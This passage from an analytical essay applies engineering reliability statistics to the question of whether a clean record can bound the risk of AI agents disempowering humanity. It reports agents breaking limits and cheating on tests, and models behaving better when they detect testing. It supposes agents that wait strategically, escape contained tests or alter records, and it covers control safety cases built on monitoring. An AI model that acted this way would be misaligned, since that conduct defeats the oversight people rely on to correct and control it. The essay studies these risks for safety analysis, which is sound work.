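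The agents' behavior is better evidence than our survival. The incidents are strong evidence that current agents do not reliably stay within the limits people set. They are weaker evidence that a more capable agent would try to take control of a country, because an agent might cheat on a test without ever trying to seize power. The July investigation could not settle this, since its agreed scope excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

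Further tests could help, but a model may recognise that it is being tested. According to OpenAI's safety report, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, even a thousand clean test runs may be weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

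## What would a survival record need in order to bear on AI disempowerment?

Engineers who build aircraft controls, nuclear plants and self-driving cars often have to judge the chance of a disaster from a record in which it has never happened. They have worked out what such a record needs to be reliable, and most of these requirements also apply to judging the risk from superhuman agents.

### Exposures that could have ended in a loss

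A survival record is evidence about the loss probability q only if it includes occasions when an agent could have taken control. A software operating record is limited in the same way, because a program with a fatal flaw can run for a thousand years without trouble if nothing in its surroundings triggers the flaw. *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a post on an engineers' mailing list, concludes that a thousand hours of such running are no better evidence than one, because moving the program to a new setting would cause the same failure after either.

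This rules out the centuries before computers, and it can also rule out years in which a superhuman agent exists. If a company ran such an agent for ten years on a sealed computer and let it only play chess against itself, those years might contain no exposures. But an agent that has a real opportunity to take control and doesn't try counts as an exposure without a loss, because q covers both whether the agent tries and whether it succeeds.

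### How many exposures would be enough?

Solving the earlier formula for E gives the number of exposures without a loss that would put a 95% upper bound on q:

E = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q).

A bound of 10% requires 29 exposures, a bound of 1% requires 299, and a bound of 0.1% requires 2,995. If one superhuman agent appeared per century, 299 exposures would take about 30,000 years.

How low the bound should be depends on how many exposures are still to come. If q is 1%, another 100 exposures carry a 63% chance of at least one loss, and even at 0.1% the chance is 9.5%. Aircraft designers have the same problem, since regulators ask for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in an airliner's critical systems. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10%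 chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

They also give a Bayesian version of the calculation. If a program has a constant but unknown failure rate, and the only evidence is that it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives 50%, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Establishing an even chance of lasting a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing. Laplace's rule gives nearly the same answer for exposures. After 300 exposures without a loss, the chance of surviving another 300 is 301/601, or about 50%.

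Strong prior knowledge can shorten the test, but then the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, testers who want even odds of a million hours without failure, but are willing to test for only a thousand, must start with essentially that much confidence in the system.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test flight software that may fail in only one ten-hour flight in a billion. The expected wait for a single failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic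 safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, though the standard acknowledges that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

Self-driving cars are an easier case, because human drivers crash often enough to provide a benchmark. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they match or beat that rate. The times in the table assume 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

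| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if the test has no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers' (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

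Google's test cars covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, another mailing-list post, accepts the arithmetic but questions the assumption of a 100-car fleet. If 100,000 cars drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

Car makers can use this shortcut because a crash harms few people and leaves everyone else able to continue and learn from it. Running many superhuman agents at once would also build the record faster, but they would all face the same humanity, and if humanity lost to even one of them, the test might end for everyone.

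A short clean record can't show that a safety measure works, either. Quigley and colleagues describe a hospital that had no avoidable deaths among 50 patients after changing its treatment of sepsis, a condition in which about 1 death in 100 nationally was avoidable. A hospital that had changed nothing would have had a 61% chance of the same result. Similarly, if q were 1%, the first 50 exposures to superhuman agents would probably pass without a loss even if the precaution against them were useless.

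### Independent exposures

The formula for E assumes that the outcomes of different exposures are independent. Copies of one AI model violate this assumption, so 299 exposures to ten families of near-identical models might count as only ten independent ones, and the upper bound on q would be 26% instead of 1%.

Using agents from different developers might seem to solve this. Software engineers have tried something similar, asking separate teams to write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. Suppose there are three versions, each wrong on one input in a million, and the system fails whenever at least two are wrong together. If their errors are independent and the system handles one input a second, its chance of failing in an hour is about

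3 × (10⁻⁶)² × 3,600,

or 1 in 93 million. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence it could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

In an experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams writing the versions never influence one another, because some inputs are harder than others. If one version gets an input wrong, the input is probably a hard one, so the other versions are more likely to fail on it too.

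AI models from rival companies may share weaknesses for the same reason. People's defences would also be much the same from one exposure to the next. If every agent that could win had to get past the same electricity grid operators and few governments, a weakness in those defences would affect every exposure.

Testing may not reveal the dependence. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers who tested the system for a century would probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed the versions failed independently, they would rate the system several hundred times safer than it was.

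### Agents like the ones to come

Past exposures also have to be exchangeable with future ones, and they are not while AI systems are becoming more capable. A developer that replaced its best model every six months would need 299 contests for control per model, more than eleven a week, to put a 1% bound on each model separately. Pooling the models would give a larger record, but most of it would come from agents weaker than the next model.

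Littlewood and Strigini distinguish two possible errors in judging a new product by older ones. The sample may be too small, or the new product may not belong to the population the sample came from. Statistics can be used to estimate the size of the first error but not the second. They say nobody has a convincing measure of how similar building software that lands an aircraft automatically is to building software that carries a pilot's commands to the wings.

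They also consider judging a product by the method that produced it. If a method has succeeded all five times it was used, and nothing else is known about it, Laplace's rule gives an 86% chance that it will succeed the next time. An AI company that had trained five safe models in a row would have the same chance with its next model, even if it had sold each of the five to a hundred million people, because only the training of each model counts as a trial of the method.

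Repairs can also make past experience less relevant. When engineers remove a fault, they may introduce a worse one, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except by running the repaired program for a long time. A developer that retrains its model after an incident faces the same problem. Even successful repairs tend to help less and less, because the faults that cause the most frequent failures tend to show up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

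Industry has rules for deciding when past use is good enough. IEC 61508 allows engineers to use some components that were not designed to the standard if they are "proven in use". The 61508 Association's *Technical Guide Proven in Use* (2023) calls the requirements very demanding. At a minimum, the user needs records of the hours in use, a formal system that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, a way to assess the data, and evidence that the old and new applications are clearly comparable. The user also needs evidence of how the manufacturer manages quality and controls product changes.

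Even then, past use can replace only some of the requirements. *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software*, a guide from the industrial equipment maker Omron, says past use can replace the rules on avoiding design faults. Engineers must still quantify dangerous hardware failures, follow the limits on how the system may be built, and specify what the system does when it detects a fault.

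Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalls being asked to assess a proven-in-use claim for the American nuclear regulator. A company and its partner wanted to use their software in new power reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. Under the proven-in-use rules, that record would count only if the old and new uses were comparable. Humanity's survival record is much longer, but it meets this requirement less well than the software's record might have, because it includes no exposure to superhuman artificial agents.

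### Measuring disempowerment

The record also has to show losses when they happen. Human extinction would be fairly easy to recognise from outside, but disempowerment might not be. Officials might go on signing decisions they could no longer change. An outcome measure could be whether people had recently overruled the most capable AI systems on something important, and whether their decision had stayed in force. If nobody has tried for years, people may have lost the power to do so without noticing.

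Even well-defined harms often go unreported. Kalra and Paddock give 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles on American roads, but one estimate puts the true figure at 103. If the record shows only a share d of losses, and whether it shows each one is a matter of chance, an exposure appears safe with probability 1 − dq. The 95% bound then becomes

q = (1 − 0.05^(1/E)) / d.

With 299 exposures, the upper bound is 1% if every loss is noticed and 2% if half go unnoticed. If the record can't show disempowerment at all, d, the share of losses noticed, is zero and the upper bound is 100%.

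Delay has a similar effect. Australia's large animals are thought to have disappeared about 13,500 years after people arrived, so an observer who checked after a thousand years could have recorded the encounter as a survival. The loss of human control might also take decades if people handed over decisions one by one. Suppose a loss takes 50 years on average to become visible, with the same chance of appearing each year until it does. The table shows what 299 apparently safe exposures would be worth after different waiting times.

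| Years of observation after each exposure | Share of losses visible | 95% upper bound on q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% |
| 50 | 63% | 1.6% |
| 150 | 95% | 1.05% |

The 50-year average is invented. The calculation would also be too optimistic for an agent that waited on purpose. An agent that expected to be in a stronger position once people depended on it might behave well until then. Its good behaviour in the first five years would be equally likely whether it was harmless or waiting.

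### Failures that nobody survives to record

If a loss killed everyone, only those who had survived every exposure could examine their record. Suppose 1,000 planets each meet one superhuman agent, and q is 90%. About 100 planets would survive, and historians on each would find a record with no losses, just as surviving historians would if q were 1%.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) called this kind of effect the "anthropic shadow". They warned that people cannot find in their recent past the disasters that would have prevented them from existing, so risk estimates based on that past may be too low. The philosopher Teru Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this gap in the record does not bias our estimates.

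Whether survival is evidence about q, the probability that a planet does not survive its one exposure, depends largely on which likelihood one uses. The probability that a planet survives is 1 − q, which makes survival evidence for a low q. But the probability that a planet survived, given that it has historians to ask the question, is 1 for every q, so on this likelihood survival is no evidence about q. People who see no bias can reply that the existence of historians also needs explaining, and that a low q makes it more probable.

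Snyder-Beattie and colleagues measured how much this worry could change their bound on natural extinction. They assumed that a species must pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before it can study its own survival. They calculated the likelihood of a 200,000-year record among species that had passed this step, using four models of how long the step takes.

In the simplest model, the step has the same chance of happening every year. The distortion is greatest when that chance is tiny, and the likelihood is then

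(1 + μt)e^(−μt)

instead of e^(−μt). The looser bound rises from 1 in 87,000 a year to about 1 in 53,000, and the stricter one from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

The effect is small because a high extinction rate leaves species little time to develop science. Suppose species typically last 1,000 years and would typically need a million years to develop it. The few that succeeded would have done so unusually fast, after about 1,000 years, so a survival record of 200,000 years would still be surprising.

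In two other models, the step either becomes more likely over time or happens in several stages. With two stages and the same rates, a typical record would be only about 2,000 years. The bias becomes severe only if early success is almost impossible. With 16 stages, for example, a 200,000-year record would be unsurprising even at the stricter bound, but the chance of developing science within the first 10,000 years would be less than one in a trillion.

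In the most extreme model, science takes a fixed time τ to develop, and the likelihood is e^(−μ(t − τ)). If τ were 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years would be evidence about extinction. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors find a fixed time implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, which suggests that the timing of such developments can vary widely.

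All four models assume that the arrival of science and the time of extinction are independent. This is reasonable for asteroids, which strike whether or not a species has developed science. It would be wrong for superhuman agents, which only a species with advanced science could build, so the small bias found for natural hazards can't be assumed to apply to them. This doesn't affect q for humanity's record so far, because the record contains no exposures to such agents for a selection effect to distort.

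Selection is less of a problem for disempowerment than for extinction, because people who lost control might still be alive to keep records. In the earlier example, a q of 15% combined a 5% chance of extinction with a 10% chance of losing control and surviving. After one exposure, 0.85/0.95, or 89%, of the planets with survivors would have a clean outcome. A long series of clean outcomes would therefore still be evidence against a q this high. But the survivors would need reliable records, and an agent that controlled their archives and communications might be able to alter those records.

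### The danger of collecting the record

Nobody can safely collect such a record by trial, because a single loss might be permanent. Suppose q is 0.1% and people try to show that it is below 1%. They would need 299 exposures to superhuman agents without a loss. The chance of disempowerment along the way would be 1 − 0.999²⁹⁹, or 26%, even though the agents were ten times safer than the test required. If q were 1%, that chance would be 95%.

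Kovarik and colleagues argue that nobody should test by experiment whether AI would cause extinction unless they are already confident that it would not. Less direct experiments usually also involve building powerful AI, which adds to any danger.

With cars, society can learn from mistakes. Kalra and Paddock expect some uncertainty to remain however much developers test before release, so they recommend pilot studies and rules that regulators can revise as evidence comes in. This approach depends on whether people can still revise the rules after something goes wrong.

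Another approach is to make extreme reliability unnecessary. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidance for nuclear plants under which designers may never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs to be safer than that must have separate protection. Similarly, people could set up barriers so that human control doesn't depend on any one agent's good behaviour. The better these barriers worked, the less chance an agent would have of winning a contest, and the less that contest would count as an exposure. A long record behind strong barriers would be evidence about the barriers, but a poor guide to what might happen without them.

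### Substitutes for a record

Because direct testing is so dangerous, people have to look for other evidence, most obviously experience with weaker agents. Developers could raise capability in small steps and study each generation before building the next. Littlewood and Strigini say that stepwise improvement can build trust in conventional machines, provided each version stays in use long enough to produce a convincing record and engineers understand how its parts affect one another. They warn that strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to another. For AI, the method also assumes that danger grows smoothly with capability. Humanity would have no past exposure to agents able to win a contest for control when the first such generation appeared, however small the step that produced it.

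Butler and Finelli's work on debugging shows how far such an extrapolation may have to go. Researchers had removed six faults from a program one at a time, and its failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to about 0.08%. A straight line fitted the logarithms of these rates fairly well. To reach the standard for flight software, the line had to continue until the rate was more than a hundred billion times lower than any measured. Even if the line held that far, finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years of testing for this program, and between 45,000 and 680,000 years across the six programs in the study.

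They conclude that tests on systems of modest reliability can show that a method of predicting failures is wrong, but can't show that it is right for systems of extreme reliability. Likewise, a control method's failure against a weak AI agent is a good reason to distrust it against a strong one, but its success is much less reason to trust it.

*Contained tests* would put a more capable agent in an artificial setting, such as a simulated company or power grid. They rely on the agent behaving there as it would outside and being unable to escape. If it could escape, the test would become a real exposure. In software engineering, *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reports that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so the limit was often whether engineers could trust the simulation and the means of deciding which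 answers were correct. Judging correctness could be much harder with a superhuman agent, since its testers might not understand what its actions were meant to achieve.

*Near misses* are more frequent than disasters. American drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death, so 1.6 million miles of driving can set a useful bound on the crash rate, while a similar bound on the death rate takes 275 million miles. But turning a crash rate into a death rate requires knowing what share of crashes are fatal, and that share could differ for self-driving cars. For AI, the corresponding figure is the chance that an incident such as the break-ins of 2026 grows into lasting disempowerment. That has never happened, so nobody can estimate the chance by counting cases. A fall in the number of known incidents would also be ambiguous, because agents could be breaking fewer rules or hiding their violations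 better.

*Theory* needs no dangerous agent, but it has to model the right situation. Kovarik and colleagues observe that the mathematics of chess is an accurate model of the game and a bad model of a war between two medieval kingdoms. A mathematical proof that an AI system is safe would have a similar weakness because, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993, proofs apply to a formal description of a product and its surroundings and don't show that the description is accurate. Proofs can also contain mistakes. By 2011 the tools for checking software had improved, but Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

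A *safety case* is meant to bring all this evidence together in a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It sets out the evidence and assumptions behind each step so that others can examine them. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a hypothetical company that wants to use an AI agent internally and has to argue that the agent will not leak sensitive information. Testers build models that try to steal data in an imitation of the company's systems, and the company measures how often its monitoring stops them.

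The argument then depends on three claims: that the testers brought out the models' full ability to steal data, that the monitoring works at least as well in real use as in the test, and that the company extrapolates cautiously from the results. A superhuman agent would make all three harder to defend. It might know ways of stealing data that no tester had thought of and find weaknesses in the real systems that the imitation lacked.

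*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) instead sketches an argument that an agent would not do serious harm even if it could. Developers would train the agent by having AI systems point out flaws in one another's answers. The argument assumes that success in these debates makes a system honest, that the system stays honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate occasional errors. The last assumption would be hard to defend if a single error could end human control.

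Littlewood and Strigini found that when a product comes from a successful method and has also passed a long test, the two together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. They also describe a cautious way to allow for mistaken assumptions, which is to suppose that the system fails whenever one of them is false. If a safety case puts q at 0.1%, and there is a 5% chance that some assumption in it is false, this method gives an upper limit of about 5.1%. Halving the doubt about the assumptions would lower that limit to about 2.6%, while halving the 0.1% would barely change it.

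Someone still has to estimate that doubt. In an old industry, one could count how many past safety cases turned out to be wrong. No such count exists for superhuman agents. Even a long list of safety cases might amount to only one or two independent trials if they all relied on the same tests or the same theory of how agents behave.
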